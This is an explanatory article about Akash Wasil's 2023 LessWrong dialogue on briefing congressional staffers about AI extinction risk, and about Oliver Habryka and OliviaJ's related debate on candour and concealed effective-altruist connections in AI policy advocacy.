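# "Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk": Akash Wasil's 2023 dialogue and Oliver Habryka's views on the same advocacy

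## What is the dialogue, and who took part in it?

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), by Akash and hath, is a written dialogue on LessWrong, a web forum whose users often discuss the dangers of advanced AI. A user called hath asks Akash Wasil how his meetings with congressional staffers went, and Wasil answers. He held about 50 to 70 meetings on those dangers in May and June 2023 with staffers, the employees of members of Congress and its committees who advise on policy and handle legislation. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4 in March, and many congressional offices were only starting to think about AI.

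Hath and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts there as "habryka", are different people. The December 2023 archive page on GreaterWrong (2023), a mirror of the forum, lists the dialogue under hath's and Wasil's names, next to a separate post that habryka published nine minutes earlier. The dialogue mentions Habryka only once, near the end, when Wasil links to one of Habryka's comments and says that it "resonates with me a lot". Habryka set out views on advocacy in a different dialogue, with a user called OliviaJ.

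LessWrong had opened the dialogue format to all its users that autumn. According to *Announcing Dialogues*, participants type into a shared editor and can see each other's replies as they are written. Any change one makes to the other's words becomes a suggestion the other can accept or reject, and both can keep adding to the text after publishing it. In the comments on that announcement, hath offered to do "something resembling an interview/podcast", mostly helping the other person lay out their thinking. Wasil saw the offer and got in touch.

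The text is an interview with one participant in the events, about half a year after them. Hath asks for explanations and rarely pushes back, and no staffer gives their own account. The number of meetings is also unclear. Wasil says 50–70, but shortly afterward hath says 60–80, and Wasil answers the question without correcting the figure.

### How the trip came about

Wasil began working on AI governance projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in March 2023. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit, founded in 2022, that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. For one project, Wasil helped write CAIS's response to a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Agencies use these requests to invite anyone to submit written views on a question before they settle their own position.

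NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) came out on 13 April. The agency wanted to know which rules, or which forms of self-regulation, would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". It planned to use the answers in a report on policy, so a good response might influence what the agency recommended but could not by itself change any law. There was also a lot of competition for the agency's attention, since NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments. (Wasil remembers the deadline as 6 June. The agency's notice gives 12 June.)

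The response from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran to more than 20 pages. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, sent out later that June, listed it among several submissions that supported licensing for frontier (the most capable) AI systems. The newsletter quotes a version of the idea that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed at a Senate hearing, in which a new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a company that did not meet safety standards.

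Working on the response left Wasil wondering where in the government such a regulator would sit, what information it would need, and what policymakers would think of the ideas. When he asked other people in AI governance, he found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. A few had, but about other subjects. He consulted roughly 10 to 20 people, and their advice conflicted. Most thought the work was important and neglected but were unsure how to do it. Several told him to go, especially if he used particular tactics, but one "fairly prominent" person explicitly told him not to. The worry, which Wasil partly shared, was that someone who did this badly could do harm.

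He had little policy experience to offset that worry. As a student he wrote for the *Harvard Political Review* and took part in the university's Institute of Politics, which he calls much more academic than real engagement with policymakers. To prepare, he asked people who had done such work about their mistakes. He also suggests role-playing meetings with policymakers one already knows, asking them for blunt feedback, and practising first where less is at stake. Two books helped him most: *Master of the Senate*, Robert Caro's volume on Lyndon Johnson's years in the Senate, and *Act of Congress*, Robert Kaiser's account of how the 2010 financial reform law passed.

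Wasil then asked CAIS whether he could go to Washington, and gave four goals:

- to raise awareness of AI risks
- to learn how congressional offices were thinking about those risks
- to learn what priorities the offices had on AI in general
- to get feedback on his ideas for the NTIA response

Only the first of these is advocacy in the ordinary sense. The other three are ways of finding things out. Wasil had no bill with him, so it would be a mistake to judge the trip by whether it got one passed.

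CAIS approved the plan but had not asked for it. Wasil calls the trip an "Akash thing" that CAIS knew about, although he introduced himself to offices as someone from CAIS. He planned to hold a few meetings and arrange many more if they seemed to go well.

In the dialogue as it stood in 2024, Wasil says that rumours spread, apparently among people in the field, that he had gone about the trip in "a rather unilateralist way", meaning on his own judgment and without regard for others whose work it might affect. He disputes this. The 10 to 20 consultations support him, though the one explicit objection counts against him. He also says that if he did it again, he would write down his reasoning, the people he had consulted and the risks he saw, and send the document to some effective altruists (EAs). Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good, and many people working on AI risk came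 from it.

### The statement on extinction risk

CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement it released on 30 May 2023, in the middle of Wasil's meetings. The signatories declared that reducing the chance of AI wiping out humanity belongs among the world's priorities, together with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

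Wasil was one of several people who drafted the sentence. They finished before he left for Washington, so nothing that staffers told him went into it. It did change how he opened his meetings, because from 30 May he could introduce himself by pointing to the statement and its list of names. He does not say how many meetings he had before and after that date. Comparing the two groups would have given some evidence of how much the statement helped in meetings with staffers.

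Wasil thinks his help was worth a great deal, though he doubted this at first. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had already published an open letter in March calling for a pause in the training of the largest AI systems, and he remembers wondering what one more letter would do. He now guesses that helping with one good sentence had more than 100 times the impact of many other things he does. He offers this number as a "fun fact", so it should be given little weight.

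### Offices, committees and chairs

In members' offices, Wasil mostly met legislative assistants, who each cover a set of issues, and legislative correspondents, who mainly answer letters from voters. He also met a few legislative directors, who oversee an office's policy work. By his account, the chief of staff, who runs the office, usually has the most influence among staff, followed by the legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and finally interns and fellows.

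The order is only a rough guide to who has influence. Someone told Wasil that every congressional office is its own start-up, which the member can run however they like. If a member or legislative director trusts an intern as the office's expert on a subject, that intern may have real influence over it. This is more likely with a new subject like AI, where nobody senior has a settled view yet, than with taxes or farming.

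A bill can also get stuck outside a member's office. One commenter, who had tried to do AI policy work in Washington in 2018, noted with some astonishment that the dialogue never mentions committees or their chairs. Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important. He warned that his summary of the process might contain a few mistakes, but it goes roughly like this.

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker of the House or the presiding officer of the Senate sends it to a committee, usually on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. An agriculture bill has an obvious committee, but Congress has none for AI. Because an AI bill may touch on commerce, security and several other fields, an advocate has to guess which committee will get it. Wasil thinks advocates can usually narrow the guess to one to three committees in each chamber.

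The committee settles the bill's text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Its chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which bills it discusses and for how long. A chair who dislikes a bill can often kill it by never bringing it up, and other members are slow to object because they want to stay on good terms with the chair. Even a chair with no objection has many other bills to deal with, so a bill also needs a committee member who treats it as a priority and keeps asking for time. If a bill goes to more than one committee, any of them may hold it up.

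After a committee approves a bill, party leaders, chiefly the Speaker and the Senate majority leader, have the most say over whether the full chamber considers it. Both chambers must then pass the same text before it goes to the president. Wasil's summary is a little too strict in saying that no bill can reach the floor without going through committee. A majority of House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, and the Senate can place a bill on its calendar without sending it to committee, though an advocate with a new idea can seldom count on either.

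In 2023 Republicans controlled the House and chaired all its committees, while Democrats did the same in the Senate. A bill on AI therefore needed support from both parties. The commenter argued that the members with the least power are the easiest to get a meeting with. His complaint has some merit, because Wasil gives the ranks of the staffers he met but not their members' committees, so readers cannot tell how many worked for a chair or for anyone close to one.

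### Publication and later changes

GreaterWrong dates the dialogue to 11:08 p.m. on 4 December 2023. An audio version, Akash's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), is dated 5 December, presumably because of a time zone difference. In February 2024 the user RobertM curated the post, LessWrong's term for selecting it for a wider readership, and praised its detail about a process that outsiders rarely see.

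The dialogue then went through LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasted. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, which the user Raemon posted in February 2025, reports that users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. The top fifty earned a place in a "Best of LessWrong" collection. The dialogue came fiftieth, and the post announcing the CAIS statement came fifth. In his own review, Wasil stood by the dialogue but revised some of its advice. Another reviewer weakly favoured including it and hoped to hear from people with policy experience whether it was accurate. The 408 users who voted were judging how valuable they found the posts, so the result doesn't show whether the dialogue is accurate.

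The text changed at some point after May 2024. In the March 2026 copy of *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, the opening line no longer includes Wasil's first name, and several answers are worded differently. His account appears there as "Orpheus16". It is the same account, since the post is listed on the LessWrong profile whose address still contains the name Wasil. An April 2026 copy of the *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives the author another display name, "Zuko's Shame".

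| Passage | Copy of May 2024 | Copy of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Wasil imagined setting up | "a licensing regime for frontier AI systems" | A body to oversee such systems, or tasks for existing agencies |
| Whom he contacted in Washington | Congressional offices, executive branch staff and some EAs | Congressional offices and executive branch staff |
| The rumours, and the document he wished he had written | Included | Absent |
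| The four or so most promising staffers | One Republican and three Democrats | No parties given |
| Going from "this is an existential risk" to working on it | "a very EA thing" | "a very rare thing" |
| Advice to donors | Give to the Center for AI Policy | Ask Wasil for his thoughts |

After the meetings, Wasil helped his friend Thomas Larsen start the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group. In the older copy, Wasil says he introduced a number of staffers to Larsen and later helped draft legislation for the group. In the newer copy, he says he introduced the staffers "to others" and doesn't mention drafting legislation for the group.

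The change about licensing is the one most likely to mislead. The newer copy first describes Wasil as thinking about oversight in general terms, but much further down, staffers still ask for draft legislation on "the licensing regime" in his NTIA response. The CAIS newsletter of June 2023 confirms that the response supported licensing, so on this point the older copy is the better guide to what Wasil was proposing when he met the staffers.

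## What happened in the meetings, and what did staff respond to?

Wasil went from a few meetings to several dozen by sending a mass email to staffers who cover technology policy. In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, he describes a fairly short email in which he mentioned that he was at CAIS, explained its work in one or two bullet points, and added another about the NTIA response. The number of replies impressed him. He credits the timing, since AI was a hot subject that hardly anyone in the offices knew much about, and he doubts he could have had as many meetings about anything else.

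### How a meeting went

Wasil met staffers in their offices or over Zoom. He usually began by asking whether they had questions about AI or would like to hear what he was working on, and most wanted him to go first. He then introduced himself and CAIS, pointing to the extinction statement once it was out. He said he was focusing on "global security risks from advanced AI" and described some broad ideas he was considering for the NTIA response. Then he paused to see what they would ask.

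Many staffers asked more about extinction. Others asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is, how it differs from other kinds of AI, and how many companies build frontier systems. Some asked about problems largely unrelated to Wasil's pitch, like deepfakes. They also wanted to know how the US could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Wasil doesn't record his answers, which is unfortunate because anyone proposing a licensing system has to address both concerns.

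Wasil sent everyone a follow-up once the NTIA response was finished. He also sent personal follow-ups after especially good meetings, such as those where a staffer wanted to show him something the office was working on.

When asked how others could do the same, Wasil says it depends on the person. He would want to know how they would answer a staffer who asks what they came to talk about, whether they are curious about other people's views, whether they will sound alarmist, and whether they can recognise when they don't know something and hedge.

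### Why he led with global security

"Global security risks" covered a long list of threats. When a LessWrong user asked for the list, Wasil replied that, if he remembered correctly, it drew on an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. He thought the overview did a good job of covering both risks that feel less speculative, such as malicious use and races between developers, and the danger of rogue AIs, which others have described as more speculative.

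The list therefore included loss of control, as well as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI, which then does the same). Wasil says he didn't hide these topics, but they were rarely his main message. He would probably emphasise them more if he did it again.

He doesn't explain this regret in the dialogue, but it may be partly because staffers were less sceptical than he had feared. He had half expected them to laugh and call extinction science fiction. Most had no strong view, many could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and some told him they were already "quite worried about SkyNet-like AIs", referring to the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Since staffers were willing to talk about Skynet, he probably had less need to put loss of control so far down the list.

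### What came of the meetings

Few of the people who took the risk seriously planned to do anything about it. Many told Wasil they were glad someone else was thinking about it, but they weren't going to and didn't expect their member of Congress to either. He concluded that people who believe something could end humanity rarely go on to consider whether to work on it.

Wasil's explanation is that a staffer has about 100 priorities. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now runs an AI advocacy group, similarly describes members of Congress as "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues" in Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). Wasil thinks he mostly got people to think about AI risk more and move it up their office's list of AI priorities. But an unconvinced person can also say "I'm glad someone is working on this" to end a conversation politely, and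 a visitor can't easily tell whether the remark is sincere or just polite.

Most offices had neither the capacity nor the interest to take the lead on AI. In about 10% of them, the member was very interested and was thinking about introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil doesn't say how many offices he visited. If every meeting was with a different office, 10% would be five to seven.

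Staffers also introduced him to two members of Congress, and he found about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help move a bill. Four is roughly 6–8% of the 50–70 meetings, but this ratio is loose because some staffers may have met him more than once and several may have come to the same meeting.

The older copy by Orpheus and hath gives a party split of one Republican to three Democrats, which doesn't show that Democrats were more receptive. If each of the four had been equally likely to come from either party, a split at least this uneven would occur five times in eight. When asked whether anything predicted who would be sympathetic, Wasil answered "Not really" and pointed to the small sample.

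Wasil thinks most of the trip's impact probably came from finding these allies and getting to know them. In a minority of cases, staffers kept sending him questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work with him on proposals. These actions are better evidence than anything people told him in person, because a staffer who introduces a visitor to a colleague risks a little of their own reputation.

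### What staff wanted from him

Many staffers asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, particularly for the licensing system he was describing. He didn't, and he learned that when you propose a regulation, people want to see a short version of it written like a bill.

The commenter who had tried AI policy work in 2018 said more bluntly that staffers get annoyed when someone brings them a problem they know nothing about and expects them to think of the solution. In his view, they want the finished product, which they will then rewrite or throw away.

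A draft also forces its author to make decisions. In a paper, one can recommend "licensing" and list considerations that might change the recommendation, but a bill has to specify which agency grants the licences, who needs one, and what happens to a company that ignores the rule. Wasil thinks this is partly why people in AI governance had produced so few drafts. The work is difficult, requires more certainty than academic writing, and involves questions that many people find less interesting, such as which agency should do what. It can also do more harm if the policy is bad. One of the better-known sets of proposals at the time was by Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Wasil liked it but called it a list of high-level ideas, because it had entries like "licensing" and "information security requirements" with no legal text.

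If he went again, Wasil would change four things:

- **Draft legislation.** He would bring some, if his organisation was comfortable with that, because people seem to take you more seriously. (He doesn't explain the condition, but US law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, and asking an office to back a particular bill counts as lobbying.)
- **A printed one-page summary** of what CAIS is and what it proposed. He made one about halfway through the trip and wishes he had done so sooner.
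- **Shorter papers.** He would have made the NTIA response much shorter.
- **Business cards**, which people "seem to love".

A former legislative fellow, writing in Stanford REAP's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, supports the advice about length, calling speed and clarity critical because staff take in so much information every day. The fellow adds that offices pay close attention to how many letters, calls and meetings they get from constituents, and on what topics. Wasil doesn't mention bringing constituents or asking them to write in, so he may not have used one of the stronger ways to get an office's attention.

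A congressional office is unlikely to use an advocate's draft legislation as it stands, because Congress has its own lawyers for writing bills. In an account on the website of IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, a Senate fellow describes "many rounds of drafting with the Senate's lawyers" before Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced a bill. An advocate's draft is still useful, mainly because it shows exactly what the advocate wants and gives the staffer something to edit.

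### How good is the evidence?

Wasil himself acknowledged the most obvious problem, that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and nobody was going to tell him if he had wasted their time or made them think worse of AI safety. The 2018 commenter went further and claimed that many staffers are hired for their skill at pretending to listen. He agreed with Wasil that relationships were worth more than exposure to ideas, since many other people are also repeatedly trying to get their own issues noticed.

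The staffers Wasil met were also self-selected, since they had chosen to answer an email about AI from a group with "AI Safety" in its name. He doesn't say how many others ignored it. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if every meeting was with a different member's office, he reached only about 9–13% of the offices. He was judging from this group when he said that the Overton window, the range of positions one can voice without being dismissed, was "extremely wide". The commenter disagreed with him about this too, mainly because he thought the US and Chinese militaries were already committed to pursuing AI.

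There is independent evidence that staff wanted to learn. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023), a law firm's note, reports that 28 staffers, including staff for a Democratic representative and a Republican senator, spent three days of the August recess at a university workshop on the benefits and risks of AI. Two CAIP employees also met more than 50 staffers, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. So Wasil's access wasn't just luck, though neither source shows how staff reacted to talk of extinction.

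His evidence is weakest on framing. He used roughly the same opening throughout, so he can't know whether opening with loss of control would have worked better or worse. Even if he had alternated between the two, four strong allies would have been far too few to show which worked better. He could have tested framing better with the mass email, by sending two versions at random and counting the replies.

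Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment of this kind. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to email each of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank. Schiff and Schiff also varied whether the message was about economic and geopolitical competition or about social and ethical effects. They measured who clicked on a link, signed up for a webinar, or attended it.

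Legislators who got a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and expert information raised engagement just as much. Messages about competition and ethics drew about the same interest, regardless of party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were significantly more likely to engage, which fits Wasil's impression that offices without a settled view were eager to talk.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that an advocate has to talk about security or China to be heard. But it took place a year before ChatGPT, none of the messages was about extinction, and clicking on a link takes much less commitment than backing a bill.

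### An insider's account

Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist, took such meetings as a Senate adviser. After 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, she advised Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, on AI for a year. She flew to Washington on 30 August 2023, about two months after Wasil's meetings ended, and her work included meeting constituents, companies and agencies to hear what they wanted.

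Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, gives practical advice close to Wasil's. She tells scientists to write a one-page policy brief and, ideally, deliver it in person. She also describes Congress as "hungry for technical expertise", noting that there were about 90 openings for 36 congressional fellows from her programme. This is good evidence of demand, because an office that takes a fellow has to find them a desk and real work. It is weaker evidence of demand for AI expertise, since the programme places scientists from many fields and the offices don't have to pay their salaries.

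*What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) also helps explain why so many staffers accepted the risk but didn't plan to work on it. It lists nine AI topics that Congress worries about: safety, bias, deception, copyright, liability, the environment, national security, education and elections. In late 2023 the Senate held nine closed forums on AI with outside experts, and Wagstaff lists "risks and doomsday scenarios" as the subject of one. A staffer could sincerely tell Wasil that extinction worried them and still have eight other AI topics to deal with, along with their work outside AI.

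Wagstaff's own bill shows that even an uncontroversial idea takes a lot of work. She drew up a list of ideas, and Kelly chose among them. Wagstaff and her colleagues then developed one into the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have set up a national strategy and a public campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. They looked for a Republican to lead it with Kelly, preferably one on the Commerce Committee. Some offices turned them down because Kelly wasn't on that committee, or because they were focused on a different AI topic. One asked whether the bill could cost nothing, and another might co-sponsor it but didn't want to lead.

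Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and the two introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff arrived. It didn't pass. In May 2025, four senators reintroduced a version that was merged with a similar bill and had no national strategy and no funding. When Wagstaff gave her talk that July, the Commerce Committee had not yet acted on it. Wasil had no senator supporting him, and he was asking for much more, a licensing system for some of the most valuable companies in the world.

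Wagstaff can't confirm what staffers thought of Wasil's pitch. She worked in one Democratic office, and she was encouraging audiences of researchers to get involved, so she had a reason to stress how welcome they would be. Serena Booth, another fellow from her cohort, worked for the Democrats on the Banking Committee and took away different lessons. Her *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* calls it a misconception that AI is largely unregulated. A 1974 law, for example, requires lenders to explain why they turned down a loan, and in her view this effectively rules out using deep learning to make the decision. Among other changes, she wants to give the federal agency that oversees mortgage finance the power to examine the technology companies that lenders rely on. Her example suggests that what counts as a good policy ask depends a lot on the committee a staffer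 works for.

### How Wasil revised his advice

By February 2024, Wasil had moved further from his 2023 framing. He wrote in a comment that he now thought it was more important to explain sudden jumps in AI capabilities, AI that can automate AI research, and intelligence explosions, in which such AI improves itself faster and faster. He also thought there was more interest in these subjects than before.

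Wasil later reviewed his own dialogue, probably in December 2024 or January 2025. He argued that telling people AI matters for national or global security was no longer as useful, because this was "now pretty well-established". He thought advocates should explain specific threats, especially misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He also thought they should bring concrete proposals, such as draft legislative language or memos with specific requests for specific agencies.

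Wasil's main reason is that policymakers in Washington have a "standard playbook" for dangerous technologies, in which they conclude that the US must lead in developing the technology because the main threat is an adversary getting it first. If AI systems might escape anyone's control, developing them first doesn't remove the danger, and rushing could make it worse. An advocate who only establishes that AI is a security issue may therefore strengthen the case for a race.

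There is some evidence that this happens. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) interviewed members of a commission that advises Congress on China. One of them, Michael Kuiken, argued that it was critical for the US to be the "first mover" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. At a House hearing that June, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army" that has "broken loose from human control". He immediately went on to warn that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025), so the threat was still that China would get there first. Advocates who mention loss of control more often, as Wasil wished he had, may also need to explain why an American system could break loose too.

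Wasil also advises people to argue from US interests. Many officials see new technology as part of a competition between great powers, and he thinks advocates who appeal to what is best for "humanity" often overlook this, especially foreign organisations. He thinks international agreements are still possible, but that officials will judge any deal mainly by what the US gets out of it. This advice is harder to follow than it looks, because the standard playbook is also an argument from US interests. To reconcile the two, an advocate has to persuade officials that a system nobody controls would threaten Americans whoever built it.

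He also warns against being confident about "what Republicans think" or "what Democrats think", since both parties are divided on AI. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey by a LessWrong user, mostly supports him. The author had one AI model search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another score them. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had weren't concentrated in either party. Both parties were fixated on China. Views on existential risk divided by party only at the extremes. The author admits the method is subjective and noisy, and the first model found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

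Several high-profile cyber incidents have since increased concern about developers losing control of their models, and lawmakers from both parties were floating proposals in September 2026, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Wasil's advice to write for the "reasonable newcomer", such as a national security expert who has just been told to find out about AI, still applies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, also from 2026, describes members and staff who still know too little about AI to regulate it well and who depend on fellows and on briefings from the industry.

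## How open should advocates be about their fears and their connections?

Wasil found congressional staffers more open-minded than he had expected, but part of the AI safety community in Washington disappointed him. He thought it was too dismissive of new policy efforts and discouraged what he calls "high-directness advocacy". In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, directness means mainly trying to tell people what you believe, rather than what they will receive well. A direct advocate who fears that AI could kill everyone says so. A less direct one with the same fear might, without saying anything false, talk about cyberattacks because the listener already worries about those.

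Wasil doesn't think everyone should always be direct, and he accepts that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were. But he hadn't expected such strong pressure against being direct. He says the pressure made it harder for him to think clearly and do advocacy, and he believes it slowed new policy efforts considerably. He names no project that it delayed, so that last claim rests on his own judgment.

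The people Wasil criticises feared that socially inept or politically incompetent newcomers would damage existing work, and he calls such fears genuine and reasonable. The commenter who tried AI policy work in 2018 calls himself socially inept, and advises newcomers to visit Washington before they move so that people there can judge their personality. Among the established people, Wasil thought the top 10% of thinkers were talented, but that many others who claimed an interest in AI policy lacked a basic understanding of how AI might cause a catastrophe. He wanted the veterans to give newcomers tips and explain exactly how newcomers might do harm, but he often got vaguer, more protective responses.

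### The charge of acting alone

The rumours that Wasil had been "unilateralist" were a serious matter in this field because one person's misjudgment can be enough to start a harmful project. Suppose ten people could each start such a project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it's a good idea. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. The usual remedy is to ask others first and take their objections seriously.

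Wasil did ask others. But requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite risk, that good projects get blocked. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, at least one of them will block it about 65% of the time. Under that rule, the one prominent person who told Wasil not to go would have stopped him. Wasil himself warns against being too "inaction-biased", and says that badly run coordination can end with nobody doing anything, which currently favours the leading AI companies.

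The charge therefore looks mostly unfair, although Wasil chose whom to consult and doesn't report the objector's reasons. He wished he had sent out a written explanation of his plans, as Thomas Larsen often did while setting up CAIP. This would have given critics something specific to object to before the meetings began, but Wasil would still have had to decide what to do if the objector said no.

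He wants more of this openness in general. He argues that people in AI policy should publish their views, and that the community should be less willing to praise those who haven't taken a stance on anything. This is partly because track records in Washington are hard to judge. Some of the relevant information is secret, and a good relationship with an official might have only a 1–10% chance of ever mattering. A community that can't tell who is achieving anything may give money and power to people who "play the game" well but never use their influence.

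### Habryka's objection to hidden connections

Habryka's complaint is mainly about concealment. He makes it in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with OliviaJ from autumn 2023, a few weeks before Wasil's. Conjecture, an AI safety company, had recently published a post accusing many people in the field of lying about how worried they were. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and later moved to Washington. She used to make much the same complaint, but the move had given her more sympathy for people who work with government.

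Habryka doesn't demand that advocates bring up extinction in every meeting. He too has trouble explaining his work to contractors and donors, who often reduce it to something familiar. Some conclude that he runs a web start-up trying to maximise engagement. He does object when people ask others not to mention their beliefs or their connections to EA. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, he says he has often heard from EAs in Washington that people there recruit fellow EAs into important policy jobs, ask them to play down their personal ties, and punish those who talk openly. He names no cases, so readers can't judge how common this is.

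Habryka does name one person he thinks was evasive about what they believed. A senator who had already mentioned "apocalyptic risks from AI" asked Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny answered "I don't know". Habryka thinks this was close to deception, because the senator had raised the subject and so a gap in understanding couldn't excuse the answer. The example is weak, since someone could honestly not know the answer to either question.

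Habryka accepts some secrecy. He would hide things from an authoritarian government, and he thinks people may hide that they are gay from a society that treats them unreasonably. He thinks EA stopped being such a case when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor and had pushed for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. Habryka believes Bankman-Fried was less than a year from using regulation to gain a near-monopoly on US derivatives trading. He says he can't clearly distinguish Bankman-Fried's methods of influence from other EAs' methods. He argues that a fraud of that size gives the public a good reason to ask who is connected to whom.

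Habryka also fears what happens if the public catches a group hiding its connections, because the group can hardly prove later that it has stopped. He imagines a "McCarthy-esque" reaction in which officials discover a close-knit, ideological network in government, can't work out who belongs to it, and start to suspect everyone.

Habryka doubts that quiet influence worked much better than speaking out. If it had, secrecy might still be worth the risk. He says people in AI governance spent about five years urging others to stay out of the media and say less about existential risk, for fear of looking like clowns. After FTX collapsed, many stopped following that advice. Several public warnings followed in 2023: the letter calling for a pause, the CAIS statement, an article by the investor Ian Hogarth, and one in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill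 everyone. Habryka thinks these moved policy and could have come at least a year earlier.

He also offers a rival explanation, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the difference and people would have laughed at such statements before. The dates don't show which explanation is right, because FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. OliviaJ was glad that CAIS spoke out, and doubted that the governance people would have done it themselves at that point. But she wasn't convinced that anyone could have spoken out before ChatGPT without the backlash the governance people feared.

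### OliviaJ's replies

OliviaJ had heard second-hand that at least one person's congressional office took them less seriously after they brought up existential risk. Other staffers told her the subject would be poorly received, but gave no specific evidence. This didn't change her mind much, because she already expected most people to find the idea weird. She thinks what matters is whether speaking up makes people more likely to do good things later, even if the advocate loses some standing now.

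Time is another obstacle. The argument that AI might take over has many steps, and arguing from there for a particular policy adds more. OliviaJ is often tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to something true that is closer to what the listener already believes, such as terrorists misusing AI or new cyberattack capabilities. Wasil used a similar list of security threats in his meetings.

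Yet she also makes one of the better arguments against doing this. A typical pitch, she says, is that AI has immense potential and immense risks, so government should balance innovation with safety. She wouldn't call that lying, but people who say it don't sound like they think we all might die. Officials who hear it may mention catastrophic risk in a press release without taking even a 10% chance of disaster seriously. She wonders whether to start many meetings by saying that she is deeply concerned about human extinction in the next decade and asking for help. She doesn't think this would always work, because people who sound grave sometimes get laughed out of the room.

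She is more lenient than Habryka about affiliations. She thinks some of the stigma attached to EA is fair, but that journalists usually report the FTX connection and leave out the years of serious thought about AI risk. Her compromise is to answer honestly if asked, never ask others to play down a connection, and otherwise feel free not to bring it up. The second rule comes from her experience with a few people in AI governance, outside Washington, who asked her to play down their friendship if anyone enquired, which meant she would seem disloyal if she told the truth. Habryka sets a higher bar for active concealment. He says you need to expect people to do something quite unreasonable if they find out, not just think their concerns are mistaken.

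Two recent *Politico* articles had described an EA network with unaccountable power in Washington. Habryka and OliviaJ were both glad the articles had come out. OliviaJ thought the exposure had so far blocked people's work "very little", which suggests they needed secrecy less than they believed, although it was early to tell.

Habryka, one of the strongest advocates of disclosure, then considered writing a public overview of the network himself, with names. He said he was bound by too many confidentiality agreements to do it easily, and he expected it to make him a lot of enemies. He also doubted that Conjecture was a good champion of honesty. He said it had once pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would hurt Conjecture's diplomacy with the AI companies, though OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different version from the company.

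### Where Wasil and Habryka differ

Wasil and Habryka don't debate each other in either dialogue, so a comparison has to rely on things they wrote for different purposes.

Wasil seems to ask for more bluntness in meetings than Habryka does. Habryka is "totally sympathetic" to people who decide that extinction isn't worth explaining to a newcomer, while Wasil wished he had emphasized loss of control more and later urged others to explain misalignment.

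A comment under Habryka's dialogue, apparently by Wasil, criticizes Washington more harshly than Wasil's own dialogue does. Its writer had spent time there and then joined a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group led by Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. In Washington, the writer often saw people withhold information strategically, deliberately frame things misleadingly, or say what they thought the other person wanted to hear. The writer grants that this may sometimes be the best move. The writer thinks people in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based, are more honest but punish anyone who says something imprecise. Many people there therefore keep quiet or repeat what a respected figure believes without being able to explain why. If the comment is Wasil's, he also sees fear of looking foolish as a threat to openness, which Habryka's dialogue barely mentions.

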